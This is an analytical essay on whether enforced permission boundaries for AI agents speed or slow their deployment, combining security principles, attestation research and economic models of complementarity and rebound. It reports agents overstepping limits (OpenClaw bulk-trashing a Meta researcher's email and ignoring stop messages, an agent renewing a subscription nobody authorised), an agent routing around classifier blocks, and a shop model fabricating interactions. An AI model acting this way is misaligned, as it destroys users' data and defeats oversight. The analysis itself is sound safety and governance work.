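# Do Verifiable Permission Boundaries Speed or Slow the Deployment of AI Agents?

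## What a permission boundary is and when it can be verified

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as running code, sending messages, moving files or making payments. A permission boundary is a limit on those actions that holds whatever the agent decides to do, because something outside the agent enforces it. Similarly, a cash machine will not pay out more than the daily limit, whatever the customer's reasons for wanting the money.

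Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that appeared in public repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which take actions. People disagree about how limits on what agents can do affect their deployment. Some expect limits to speed deployment, because people are readier to hand work to an agent when they know the worst it can do. Others expect setup, interruptions and refusals of legitimate requests to slow it. Some also worry that limits speed deployment too much by inviting people to hand over more than they should. Who is right depends partly on what counts as a limit and how deployment is measured.

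### Delegation, credentials and least privilege

Delegating to an agent means giving it work, and usually access as well. The access comes as a credential, such as a password, key or token, that a service accepts in place of the person. When a service receives a request with a credential, it must determine who is acting (authentication) and what that party may do (authorisation). *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial that gave computer security much of its vocabulary, already distinguished between the two.

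Authorisation is fairly manageable for ordinary software because programmers fix in advance what the program will request. An agent chooses its steps as it runs, so a valid credential is weak evidence that anyone wanted a particular step. The chain of delegation can also be long. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the person, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, any sub-agents it starts and the services at the end of the chain, and in a well-built system authority only shrinks as it is passed down.

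Under the classic principle of least privilege, a program or user should have only the access its task needs. The main reason is to limit the damage from an accident or error. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency.

Two of the companion principles in the 1975 paper bear directly on agents. Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including during start-up and recovery. Fail-safe defaults mean that nothing has access until someone grants it, which makes mistakes easier to notice. When a list of permissions contains a mistake, the system refuses something legitimate and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions lets something through and quite possibly nobody notices.

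### One request, five controls

Suppose someone tells an agent to "tidy my inbox". The agent misjudges an old folder and tries to delete it, along with the signed lease inside. The control in place determines whether it succeeds.

An instruction is a sentence the person types, such as "ask me before you delete anything". The agent processes it along with everything else in the conversation and usually complies. If it does not, nothing else prevents it from deleting the lease.

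An approval prompt halts the action until a person answers. If the software enforces the wait, the agent cannot skip it. But the lease is protected only if the person is there, reads a line such as "delete 340 messages in Old Flat?" and remembers what the folder holds. People often say yes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants approved many actions outside the task at hand.

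Automated review gives the decision to a second model. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which this second model, called a classifier, judges whether actions are acceptable before they run. By default, the classifier blocks actions that would irreversibly destroy files that existed before the session. A reviewer with a similar rule for email would probably catch the lease, but it might not. Anthropic warns users that the mode "does not guarantee safety".

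The mailbox itself enforces a permission boundary. An app that wants access to Gmail must request a scope, a named bundle of access rights attached to its credential. Under the read-only scope, the agent can recommend deleting the folder, but Gmail will block any attempt to delete it. Under the "modify" scope, the agent can move the lease to the trash but cannot permanently delete it right away. Full access allows immediate, permanent deletion, and Google tells developers to request it only if their app needs that. These limits hold even if nobody is watching and the agent forgets an instruction, misreads it or obeys a hostile email.

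A log written after the fact can't prevent an action. The owner can learn from it that the folder was deleted at 3:14 p.m., but that is of little use unless the lease is still in the trash. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this sort of protection to an unbreakable padlock on a flimsy file cabinet. The thief still gets in, but the owner can see the damage. They added that on a computer, a clever attacker can undo both the damage and the record of it.

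Real products mix these controls. Claude Code users can add a deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all other checks. But the rule blocks only actions that match its wording, and Anthropic notes that in one configuration the agent can run commands in forms that the rules do not match.

### From the user's rule to its enforcement

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) classifies permission systems by how the user states a rule, how the system turns it into an internal policy, and how the system enforces that policy while the agent runs. The paper applies this taxonomy to 21 proposed systems and compares them with five commercial agents: Claude, Claude Cowork, Codex, and ChatGPT in its chat and agent modes.

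Some systems take no permission rules from users. Others accept plain language, offer a fixed menu such as "always", "once" or "never", or let users write their own code. A model may guess the policy from the user's request, or the system may use the user's rule directly as its internal rule. From loosest to strictest, a system can enforce the policy by relying on the agent to comply, using AI guardrails or enforcement code written by a model, using conventional software with no AI in it, or asking a person each time.

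An error can occur at any of these steps. For example, a user might write "never delete anything important", and a model might turn this into a rule that protects only starred messages. Even if software enforces that rule flawlessly, the agent could still delete an unstarred message containing the user's lease.

Of the 21 systems, twelve spare users much of the work of writing rules, eleven ground their rules in formal methods, and twelve enforce them deterministically, including three that do so by asking the user. No system does all three, and none proves that its enforcement code is correct. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later. The commercial agents were better at letting users change permissions but worse on nearly everything else. They mostly asked the user repeatedly, and when they didn't, they tended to rely on a reviewing model that the user had little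 control over.

### Who can check, what they can check and when

A boundary is verifiable when someone other than the party that set it can check it. Suppose a company's administrator gives the inbox agent the "modify" scope. The employee who uses the mailbox can check the rule by looking up the scope in the account settings. An outside auditor with a test account can check enforcement by having the agent try to permanently erase a dummy message and seeing whether Gmail blocks the deletion. After a month, any of them with access to the log can compare it with the state of the mailbox.

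None of these checks is enough alone. The employee can read a rule without learning whether the software applies it. The dummy message shows that one route is closed, but others may be open. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that preventing all unauthorised use is a negative requirement, which one could prove only by anticipating every threat. The log helps only if it is complete and nobody can edit it undetected. The employee can use a check to decide whether to delegate only if it happens before the agent starts; a later check can only inform the next such decision.

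Checking is hardest when the agent runs on somebody else's server. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a system for this case. The developer loads an open-source guardrail, software that screens what the agent does or says, into a hardware-isolated part of the machine and runs the private agent under it. The platform computes a hash of the guardrail program, a short string that changes if anyone alters the code. For each response, the platform signs a statement containing this hash and a second one that covers the user's input and the response. The user computes the expected guardrail hash from the public code and compares it with the signed one, without seeing the agent itself.

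In simulated attacks, this check detected an altered line of guardrail code in all 10 trials and an altered response in all 100. It slowed responses by about a third, and the server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as the small machine that could otherwise have run the agent. The user still has to trust the cloud provider, in this case Amazon, to measure the code honestly.

Other designs try to verify more than the code. *AI Identity* (2026) pairs this kind of attestation with tamper-evident logs that span several organisations. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) compares an agent's observed actions with the job it was authorised to do. *Proof of Execution* (2026) binds the authorisation, the route by which the system enforced it and the resulting record into one object that a program can check. It also shows that the record is complete if only the component that carries out actions holds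 the credentials, since the agent then cannot act without being logged. These are all research architectures, whereas the employee with the inbox agent has a settings page and perhaps an activity log.

### Visible controls and effective ones

A proof can show that a control ran without showing that it worked. One guardrail that Jin and colleagues tested, a content-safety model, caught only 54% of the unsafe items, so a user with valid proof that it had screened an answer could still have received an unsafe one. Jin and colleagues say that nobody should advertise their method as proof of safety, because a malicious developer can study the open-source guardrail and find ways around it.

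Whether a user can see a control and whether the control limits the agent are separate matters, and all four combinations occur.

| | Effective | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| The user sees it | A read-only scope on a consent screen | "Ask me first" typed into the chat; an approval setting that sometimes lets actions through unasked |
| The user does not see it | An administrator's network rule that blocks unapproved destinations | A reviewing model that runs without notice and misses dangerous actions |

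The approval setting in the table comes from a real case. Michael and Roesner set a permission in the Claude chatbot to "Needs approval", and it still created an email draft without asking. The browser's console showed that the software had marked the call as needing no approval. Users could prevent this only by blocking the tool altogether. In Claude Cowork, they could not withdraw a session's access to a folder once they had granted it. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser. Codex was more open, with a separate switch for automated review that was off by default. These tests date from May and June 2026 and the products change quickly, but the results show that users can have less control than a permission menu suggests.

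People decide how much to delegate to an agent largely by the controls they can see, but the harm depends on how well the controls work. A visible but weak control could therefore increase both delegation and harm, while a strong control that nobody can see would reduce harm but might not lead anyone to delegate. Verification could make people's beliefs about a control more accurate.

### Five hard cases

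The best-known failure of an agent limit involves OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and, according to Krebs on Security (2026), is most useful when it has complete access to a person's digital life. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta, asked it to suggest what to archive or delete in an inbox and added "don't action until I tell you to". According to Yue's account, reproduced in Willison (2026), the same instruction had been working well on a small "toy" inbox. The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses a conversation too long for the model's working memory, and the instruction was lost. The agent began trashing mail in bulk. Yue sent it four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m., the last being "STOP OPENCLAW", and finally had to run to the computer. The OECD's incident record,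 *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), puts the loss at hundreds of emails. Yue called it a "rookie mistake", as Ahmed reported in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (2026).

The instruction that Yue later paraphrased as "confirm before acting" relied on the agent alone to raise the question, so it was not an approval prompt, although it sounds like one. A read-only scope would have stopped every deletion. The "modify" scope would not have prevented the mess, because it allows moving messages to the trash, which is what the commands in Yue's screenshot did, but it would have kept the mail recoverable for a time. The instruction's success on the toy inbox was evidence about the agent under the conditions of that trial, while a scope works the same way on ten messages and on a hundred thousand. Claude Code has a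 similar weakness. Its classifier respects limits that users state in conversation, but it rereads them from the transcript at each check, so compaction can remove them. Anthropic recommends a deny rule to anyone who wants a hard guarantee.

A read-only credential is clearly a boundary against deletion, but it does not stop the agent from reading the lease and sending its contents elsewhere through another tool. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) discusses an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. A required approval can hold back the reply, but it cannot undo the reading of sensitive records. The guide also warns that a connector that is read-only today may gain a write action in an update. Naming a boundary by the effect it limits is therefore safer than calling an agent "restricted".

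A sandbox is an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. It puts a boundary around the machine the agent runs on, but the mailbox is on a different machine. If the sandboxed agent holds a full-access Gmail credential and can reach Google's servers, it can delete the lease from inside the sandbox. OpenAI therefore asks for both limits on the runtime and separate authorisation at the service the agent acts on.

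A classifier that blocks most dangerous commands is automated review rather than a permission boundary, because whether an action passes depends on a model's judgement and nobody can list in advance what the agent is unable to do. Like a boundary, it sits outside the agent and its refusals are binding. Claude Code does not run a blocked action, and under server-side review it also denies an action when no verdict comes back. But the agent can try another route to the same end, and in an unattended run it keeps working after repeated blocks. A good classifier may still prevent more harm than a boundary so wide that it permits permanent deletion. OpenAI similarly distinguishes enforced controls from advisory checks, and holds that an advisory check should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

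Finally, a payment service might refuse any purchase above $50. An agent could still make forty purchases of $45 and spend $1,800, because the cap limits the size of each purchase but not the total. The payment service could fix this simple case by keeping a running total. But if the agent can buy through several services, none of them has a record of all its spending, and Surapani and colleagues count limits on accumulated actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation. Even a perfect budget doesn't control what the money is used for. OpenAI gives the example of an invoice-processing agent that renews a lapsing document-signing subscription. The vendor and the amount may both be permitted, but nobody had authorised the agent to enter into a contract.

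### Four measures of deployment

"Deployment" may refer to how many organisations adopt agents, how much work the agents do, how much access they have, or how long they run unattended. A single control can increase one of these while reducing another. Limiting an inbox agent to read-only access might persuade a cautious law firm to adopt it, but staff would still have to delete emails themselves. Approval prompts might also reassure the firm, but the agent could then run unattended only between prompts.

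Automated review mainly affects the last measure. Current versions of Claude Code start interactive terminal and VS Code sessions in auto mode by default, so the agent stops less often even where its credentials haven't changed. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, those sessions start in manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. A hospital and a software company could therefore both count as adopters of the same product but let it run alone for very different lengths of time.

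The measures can also move in opposite directions in ways a survey would miss. OpenAI cautions that controls which make legitimate work difficult can discourage adoption or push users toward less governed tools. If an employee gives up on the approved inbox agent and installs another at home with full access to the same mail, the company's count of deployed agents falls while the amount of access agents hold rises.

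## What it means for safety controls and adoption to be complements

Anyone who expects limits on agents to speed their deployment is claiming that controls and delegation are complements. In price theory, two goods are complements if a higher price for one reduces purchases of the other, as with printers and ink. Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, use a broader definition, which they trace to the economist Francis Edgeworth: activities are complements if "doing more of one thing increases the returns to doing more of another". This definition doesn't depend on prices, so it also covers choices such as how a company organises its factories or what it lets an agent do.

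To state this exactly, let G(d, c) be a user's net gain from delegating d actions to an agent under a level of control c. Control and delegation are complements if, whenever d′ is greater than d and c′ is stricter than c,

G(d′, c′) − G(d, c′) ≥ G(d′, c) − G(d, c)

The left side is the gain from extra delegation under the stricter control, and the right side is the gain from the same extra delegation under the looser one. Mathematicians call this property increasing differences. Rearranging the terms shows that it is symmetric, so if control makes delegation more worthwhile, delegation also makes control more worthwhile. Donald Topkis, who published the first results in this area in 1978, showed that when the property holds, a user who faces a stricter control will choose at least as much delegation as before. The proof does not need smooth curves or small steps, so it applies to a control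 that is either on or off.

A control can complement delegation even if it is a net loss. Van Biesebroeck (2006), in *Complementarities in Automobile Production*, found a similar pattern in North American car plants. Building many models in one plant lowered productivity, and so did flexible assembly lines, but the flexible lines reduced the productivity lost by building many models.

Companies can also be slow to adopt complements. Milgrom and Roberts point out that changing one part of a system may make results worse even when changing all the parts together would improve them. A company that buys controls before it has agents pays for something it doesn't use, and one that deploys agents without controls may suffer losses. Either might give up before it has both and can profit from the combination.

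### A shop with a refund agent

Suppose a shop owner lets an agent settle customer complaints, starting with the most worthwhile cases. The first action saves $10 of staff time and each further one saves a cent less, so the marginal benefit after d actions is 10 − 0.01d dollars. The owner expects to lose $6 per action through mistaken refunds, and so gains by delegating until the marginal benefit falls to $6, at 400 actions. These figures are invented, and only the direction in which they change matters.

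Now the payment service enforces a cap on refunds. The owner expects to lose only $2 per action, but staff have to deal with the exceptions, which adds $1 of friction. The owner delegates until the benefit falls to $3, at 700 actions. If the friction is $5 instead, the total cost per action is $7 and the owner stops at 300. The same cap speeds deployment in one shop and slows it in another. In general,

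d = 100 × (10 − perceived risk − friction)

so a control increases delegation only if it lowers perceived risk by more than the friction it adds. Here the limit is $4.

The formal definition gives the same answer. Increasing delegation from 400 to 500 actions saves $550 of staff time. Without the cap, the extra 100 actions cost $600 in expected losses, for a net loss of $50. With the cap and $1 of friction per action, they cost $300 in total, for a net gain of $250, so the cap is a complement to delegation. With $5 of friction per action, the net loss is $150, which is worse than having no cap.

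A one-off cost, by contrast, affects whether the owner accepts the control but not how much the owner then delegates. With $1 of friction, the cap raises the owner's total net gain from $800 to $2,450, so the owner would pay up to $1,650 to set it up. At any higher price, the owner would do without the cap and stay at 400 actions.

Controls can also bring in new users. An owner who expected to lose $11 per action would not use the agent, since each action saves at most $10. A frictionless control that cut the expected loss to $6 would lead that owner to delegate 400 actions.

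### Why a correlation is not enough

Vendors often cite history to argue that safety controls and adoption are complements. *Governance Is a Developer Experience Problem*, from Docker, which sells tools for running software in isolated containers, argues that "adoption follows trust". It says that cloud computing spread faster once organisations became comfortable with cloud governance, and that agents will do the same.

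But controls and adoption can rise together even when the controls slow adoption. Suppose a retail chain gets $20 rather than $10 from its first delegated action, and its insurer requires the cap with $5 of friction. The cap would reduce the chain's delegation from 1,400 actions to 1,300. Yet someone comparing the chain with the small shop, which has no cap and delegates 400 actions, might conclude that caps more than triple delegation.

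Gentzkow (2006), in *Valuing New Goods in a Model with Complementarities*, faced this problem with the print and online editions of the Washington Post. In raw data from Washington DC, the editions looked like strong complements because people who read one often read the other, but some people read both because they like news. Gentzkow therefore used factors that made the online edition easier to reach without changing the appeal of print, such as internet access at work. He also used readers' choices over several days. Someone for whom the editions are complements tends to read both on some days and neither on others, while a news enthusiast who treats them as substitutes is more likely to alternate. With these corrections, he found that the editions were substitutes and that the online edition reduced print readership by about 27,000 a day.

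Technically skilled companies may get more out of both agents and controls, so the two could be adopted together even if neither makes the other more valuable. Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, show that hidden causes of this kind can bias several standard tests in the same direction, so agreement between the tests is weak evidence. They propose finding something outside the company that affects the adoption of each practice but is unrelated to these hidden causes. For example, a cloud provider might make narrow permissions free in some regions before others. Randomly assigning the control would be better still.

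The lack of a correlation wouldn't settle the question either, because firms may adopt complementary technologies at different times if each requires learning or a large fixed cost, as Van Biesebroeck notes. Ennen and Richter's review of the empirical literature found mixed evidence for complementarity between individual practices within firms. So it is unsafe to assume that agents and permission boundaries are complements just because the idea is plausible.

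### When safer actions add up to more harm

Faster deployment may or may not be safer. In the model, total harm is the true risk per action multiplied by the number of actions, but the owner decides how much to delegate based on the perceived risk, which may differ from the true risk.

| Case | Perceived risk | Friction | Actions | True risk | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | $6 | $0 | 400 | $6 | $2,400 |
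| Effective cap, little friction | $2 | $1 | 700 | $2 | $1,400 |
| Effective cap, much friction | $2 | $5 | 300 | $2 | $600 |
| Cap weaker than it looks | $2 | $1 | 700 | $4 | $2,800 |
| The weak cap after an accurate check | $4 | $1 | 500 | $4 | $2,000 |
| Effective cap the owner doesn't know about | $6 | $0 | 400 | $2 | $800 |

A cap might be weaker than it looks because the agent can refund the same order twice. Each action is still safer than it was with no cap, but the owner delegates so many more actions that total harm rises from $2,400 to $2,800. At 700 actions, the cap reduces total harm only if it brings the true risk below about $3.43 per action. A cap that appears to remove two-thirds of the risk must therefore actually remove at least 43% of it.

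The owner with the weak cap is also over-delegating, meaning delegating more than the actual risk justifies. An accurate check would reduce delegation from 700 actions to 500. Verification can therefore slow deployment, and should when a control is worse than it looks, but it speeds deployment when a control is better than it looks. If the owner in the last row learned about the effective cap, delegation would double to 800 actions and harm to $1,600, still well below the original $2,400.

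Energy economists have studied a similar problem, in which people who buy a more efficient appliance use it more and lose part of the expected saving. They call this loss the rebound effect. *The Rebound Effect and Energy Efficiency Policy* (Gillingham, Rapson and Wagner, 2015) gives the example of an air conditioner that should save 10 kilowatt-hours a year but saves only 9, a rebound of 10%. If the shop had stayed at 400 actions, the effective cap would have cut harm by $1,600. With $1 of friction, it cuts harm by only $1,000 because the shop delegates more, a rebound of 37.5%. The paper also distinguishes a free gain in efficiency from one that brings higher costs or other changes. Permission boundaries are usually the second kind, and their friction limits the rebound. Without the $1 of friction, the shop would delegate 800 actions and harm would be $200 higher.

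A rebound of more than 100% is known as backfire, and it can happen even if the user judges the risk correctly. Let r be the risk per action and d(r) the number of actions the user chooses at that risk. Total harm is H(r) = r × d(r), and its derivative is

H′(r) = d(r) + r × d′(r) = d(r) × (1 − ε), where ε = −r × d′(r) / d(r)

Here ε is the elasticity of delegation with respect to risk, roughly the percentage by which delegation grows when risk falls by 1%. A small cut in risk reduces total harm if ε is below 1 and increases it if ε is above 1, because delegation then grows proportionally faster than risk shrinks. A large cut increases total harm if delegation rises by a larger factor than risk falls.

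Suppose the shop owner correctly expects to lose $9 per action and so delegates only 100 actions, for a total harm of $900. A frictionless control cuts the risk to $6. Delegation quadruples to 400 actions while the risk falls by only a third, so total harm rises to $2,400. Without friction, the elasticity in this model is r / (10 − r), which is above 1 when the risk r is above $5. Total harm therefore rises as the risk falls from $9 to $5, peaks at $2,500 and then declines. It falls below the original $900 only if the control cuts the risk to less than $1. A modest improvement is most likely to increase total harm when the agent was previously so risky that people hardly used it.

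How often this happens in practice is a separate question. Gillingham and colleagues found little support for backfire in energy use. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which competing AI developers respond to a safety breakthrough by taking more risk. Competition can cancel the whole benefit, but total risk rises only under restrictive assumptions that are "highly unlikely to apply in practice". The model covers the risk of a disaster in a race, not the sum of many small losses, so it applies to the shop only by analogy. Hause (2006), in *Offsetting Behavior and the Benefits of Safety Regulations*, worked out when potential accident victims more than undo a protection. In Hause's model, more risk-averse people undo a larger share of the protection. If the same holds for agents, the cautious organisations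 that boundaries are supposed to win over may also undo the largest share of the protection.

The shop model may also understate the danger, because it holds the risk of each action fixed. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (2026) models delegation on the hypothesis that one incident makes others more likely. It cites an Anthropic trial in which a model running a small shop fabricated an interaction and then produced related confabulations. If incidents cluster like this, the increase from 400 actions to 700 could more than offset the apparent drop in risk from the cap.

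Each failure may also do more damage as trust grows. *AI Safety* (2024) compares some safety measures to the chalk that helps a climber get higher before falling. An owner who has come to trust the refund agent, for example, might give it access to supplier accounts, where a mistake costs far more. The comparison works only if a failure is bound to happen eventually, so it doesn't apply to a boundary that makes that kind of failure impossible.

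### Who bears the harm

An owner can be better off even when an agent causes more harm. When the risk fell from $9 to $6, the agent caused an extra $1,500 of losses but saved an extra $2,250 of staff time, so the owner's net gain rose from $50 to $800. If the owner pays for all the losses and foresaw them correctly, nobody has reason to object. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* makes the same point about safety devices that lead people to drive more aggressively. These drivers save time, a benefit that a count of deaths and injuries leaves out.

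When other people bear some of the harm, a rebound can reduce overall welfare, but only if its external costs exceed the users' private gains, according to Gillingham and colleagues. *The Value of Technology Improvements in Games with Externalities* (Hoy and Polborn, 2014) proves a related result for people who each choose how careful to be. A better safety technology always leaves them better off if nobody's care affects anyone else. But if one person's care protects others and the technology makes everyone less careful, they can all end up worse off, even if the technology is free.

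Hoy and Polborn also find that a safety technology's effect on how much care people take depends on how it protects them. One that reduces the size of a loss, such as a seat belt, always makes care less worthwhile, but one that reduces the chance of a loss can make care more or less worthwhile. Better brakes may make it more worthwhile for a driver to pay attention, while rumble strips make it less important to be well rested. A refund cap is like the seat belt, since it gives the owner less reason to read the agent's reports. A screen that shows which order the agent is about to refund might work more like the brakes.

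Suppose the shop's agent sometimes sends one customer's details to another, with an expected harm to customers of $3 per action, none of which the shop pays for. A refund cap does not reduce this risk. When the cap lowers the shop's own risk from $9 to $6 without friction, harm to customers rises from $300 to $1,200, and this $900 increase is more than the owner's gain of $750. If the control had also cut the customers' risk by a third, to $2, their harm would have risen by only $500, and the change would have been worthwhile overall. Studies of product safety rules disagree on whether protecting users increases harm to others in this way, according to *The Impact of Safety Regulations on Externalities* (2003).

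A shop that paid for none of the harm would keep delegating until one more action brought no benefit, which happens at 1,000 actions. *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, an article on accident law, describes the same problem under rules that excuse anyone who took due care. People take the required care but do too much of the activity. For example, they don't speed, but they "drive even when the expected harm they inflict on others outweighs their own benefit" (*Negligence and Insufficient Activity*).

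A shop like this would keep all the protection from a safer agent, because it already delegates everything worth delegating. Modeling Cooperation similarly argues that safety improvements may help most where AI developers give little attention to safety and already push performance as far as is practical. The worst case is a boundary that makes the delegator feel safe, and so delegate more, without protecting anyone else.

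*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) models this conflict for agents that work inside a user's account on a platform. If the platform can shut out any agent, users and agent developers invest too little, because the platform could cut them off afterwards. If users can let in any agent, investment recovers, but developers spend too little on safety because part of the harm falls on the platform and third parties. Simulations suggest that a compromise can do better than either. Under it, the platform must admit agents that meet verifiable requirements, such as revocable authorisation and audit records, but may refuse the rest. Zhang and Xu chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the simulations don't show how large the benefit would be.

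Other companies may also respond to a control. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a creator that builds a general-purpose AI and specialist firms that adapt it. In this model, a weak safety standard that applies only to the specialists can make the final product less safe than no standard would. Suitable standards for both parties improve safety and performance together.

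### The argument in five premises

The idea that safer agents will spread faster already guides policy. The *AI Agent Standards Initiative* at NIST, the US standards agency, uses technical standards and open protocols to help agents become "widely adopted with confidence". Applying this idea to permission boundaries requires four premises.

1. Fear of loss is what limits deployment. An executive quoted by Fortune (2025) called security and governance the main obstacle to wider use of agents, but the reasons people give are weak evidence of what would change their behaviour. If the shop has only 400 complaints worth delegating, the cap reduces harm without adding a single action. The premise would be false if organisations that received strong boundaries at no cost delegated no more than before, or if they expanded only when agents became cheaper or more capable. It would also be false if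 the real obstacle were platforms that refuse to admit agents.

2. Buyers can see a boundary and respond to it. To test this, an experimenter could give everyone the same boundary but tell only half of them about it. If both halves delegated the same amount, the premise would fail. The premise would survive if people delegated just as much under a weak boundary that looks strong, but harm could then rise, as it did with the weak cap.

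3. Boundaries as people actually set them remove much needless access. The cap in the example cuts the expected loss from $6 to $2, but a hurried administrator might set it so high that it hardly ever applies. Researchers can compare the access that agents hold with the access they use. If most of what they hold goes unused, the boundaries have left the needless access in place. A gap wouldn't prove this for every permission, since an agent may need some of them only in rare cases.

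4. The friction is smaller than the gain. Evidence against this would include legitimate requests that the boundary refused, tasks that people abandoned, and staff who moved to tools without the boundary. Researchers would have to compare these costs with the value of the additional work that people delegated. Counting prompts isn't enough, because one prompt that interrupts an overnight job can cost more than twenty during the day.

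Together these premises imply only that boundaries speed deployment. To conclude that boundaries also make it safer, one more is necessary.

5. Users do not expand delegation enough to undo the protection. Incidents per action are the wrong measure for testing this. When the shop's risk fell from $9 to $6, that rate improved by a third while total harm went from $900 to $2,400. The premise would fail if total harm rose after a boundary came in and the boundary had caused the rise, for instance by leading users to delegate more actions or riskier ones. A before-and-after comparison could mislead, because agents might have spread anyway. Researchers would need a comparable group without the boundary, and they would have to count the harm to people outside the organisation.

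## Whether organisations hold back AI agents for want of boundaries

Dev Rishi, who runs the AI business of the security company Rubrik, called security and governance the main obstacle to wider use of agents. *The race to deploy an AI workforce faces one important trust gap* (Gerut, 2025) reports that he had spent four months meeting executives from 180 companies. About half of the companies were building prototypes, 25% were turning prototypes into formal production systems, 13% were scaling agents across the business and 12% had not started. None had reached Rishi's final stage, fully autonomous AI.

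If these figures are right, fear did not stop most companies from trying agents, since 88% had at least begun. Rishi said the trouble comes later, when companies want to move from agents that look things up to agents that act. If so, security would limit how much access agents get more than how many organisations use them. The companies still building prototypes expected to reach production within two years, so they apparently thought they could overcome the obstacle.

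### Who asks and who answers

Rishi's account covers 180 companies, but it summarises sales-side conversations rather than answers to a fixed survey question. The companies were those whose executives met a security company's head of AI, and a company that had looked at agents and found no use for them had little reason to take the meeting. Rubrik also gains if buyers believe that security is what keeps them from using agents.

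Surveys that go mainly to security staff probably also overstate the number of companies for which security is the main obstacle, though nobody knows by how much. Security staff see the attacks and near misses, but they may never hear about a project that the finance director cancelled because it saved no money. They also take the blame for a breach and get little credit for a successful deployment. And in any department, worry about security is a more respectable reason for delay than not knowing what to do with the technology.

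US health care offers a precedent. Hospitals and doctors often said that privacy law kept them from sharing patient records electronically. Mello and colleagues (2018) concluded that these worries probably reflected mainly economic concerns, and that cheaper systems or larger incentives might do more than loosening the law further. The legal difficulties were real, but removing them might not have changed what providers did.

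The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026) states that "authorization, not capability, is now the critical bottleneck". The Forum doesn't sell security products, but it wrote the report with Capgemini, a consultancy that helps companies adopt AI. The evidence comes from working-group meetings, workshops and interviews with practitioners, so it shows what kinds of difficulty occur but not how common each is.

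The Forum describes organisations that can say what an agent is able to do but often have no consistent way to decide what it may do in a particular workflow. This is also a different problem from a lack of boundaries. A payment service can enforce a $50 limit as soon as someone chooses the number. If the finance and legal departments can't agree on the number, or on who answers for the agent's mistakes, better enforcement won't help them. The Forum therefore proposes a written record for each deployment that sets out the agent's authority, the controls on it, the evidence required and the people accountable.

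In Gerut's article, "security and governance" covers a similar mixture of concerns. Kathleen Peters of Experian, the credit-reporting company, wanted to know what a company could fall back on after a hallucination or a power outage. A boundary can limit the damage from an invented answer, but it can't correct the answer or help in a power outage. Chandhu Nair of Lowe's, the home-improvement chain, said that the company had many agents and no proper way to map them. Of the two requirements Rishi named for trust, a verifiable boundary would supply confidence that agents stay within policy, but not clear procedures for when something goes wrong.

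A better survey would include companies that decided against agents, and would cover decisions rather than opinions. For example, researchers could ask each company which agent project it most recently stopped or narrowed, who made the decision and what would have reversed it. They would list unreliable output, integration work, price and poor returns alongside security as possible reasons, in random order, so that the question did not favour any of them.

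### Other reasons to wait

Even an honest answer about the "main obstacle" may not predict what would change a company's behaviour. The shop owner who expected to lose $11 per action, more than the agent could save, would accurately give "risk" as the reason for not using it. But the owner would also start delegating, even without a boundary, if a more capable agent saved $12 on the best cases. The decision depends on whether the savings exceed the expected loss, so either lower risk or greater savings can change it.

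Unreliability raises the costs in that calculation and lowers the benefits, because a wrong refund loses money and also fails to settle the complaint. A boundary helps only with the costs. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its models could handle more autonomy than people gave them, which it called a "deployment overhang". According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, Anthropic cited an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. But the estimate was for a 50% success rate, so a manager could reasonably decide to wait for a better model, and several have since come out.

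Integration can also hold a company back even when it doesn't fear a loss. Rakesh Jain of Mass General Brigham told Gerut's panel that the hospital system was waiting to see which agents Salesforce, Workday and ServiceNow would build, because building its own might duplicate them. It would then buy those agents and build only what was missing. Even a free and perfectly verified boundary would not end that wait. Jain also insisted that doctors validate everything before any action, so in clinical work a boundary might let the hospital system adopt more agents but would not let them run unattended.

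Returns also affect adoption, and Lowe's is the clearest case. Nair said that each of its 250,000 store associates had an agent with extensive product knowledge, and that it had become the company's fastest-adopted technology. Many of the newer associates are not tradespeople, so the help is valuable to them. When a product is good, Nair said, "the adoption just goes through the roof". This supports the view that value drives adoption, but not very strongly, because an assistant that answers questions about plumbing supplies can do little harm, and a company that feared losses would start with the same kind of agent. The Forum advises organisations to begin with workflows whose errors are minor and reversible.

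The high share of agent use in software development is ambiguous in the same way. Software development accounts for nearly half of agent tool calls through Anthropic's public interface, and no other field accounts for more than a few percent. This could be because programmers were the first to build agents and had the skills to connect them, or because version control lets programmers inspect and undo changes. We can't tell from the usage figures which explanation is right.

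### OpenClaw and the people who did not wait

Some people took up OpenClaw, the agent that deleted a Meta researcher's email, despite its weak boundaries. Peter Steinberger started it as a weekend project in November 2025. By 15 February 2026 it had 600 contributors and 196,000 stars on GitHub, the site where developers share code (Willison, 2026). GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* calls it the fastest-growing project in the site's history, with about 388,000 stars and 81,000 forks by 26 August.

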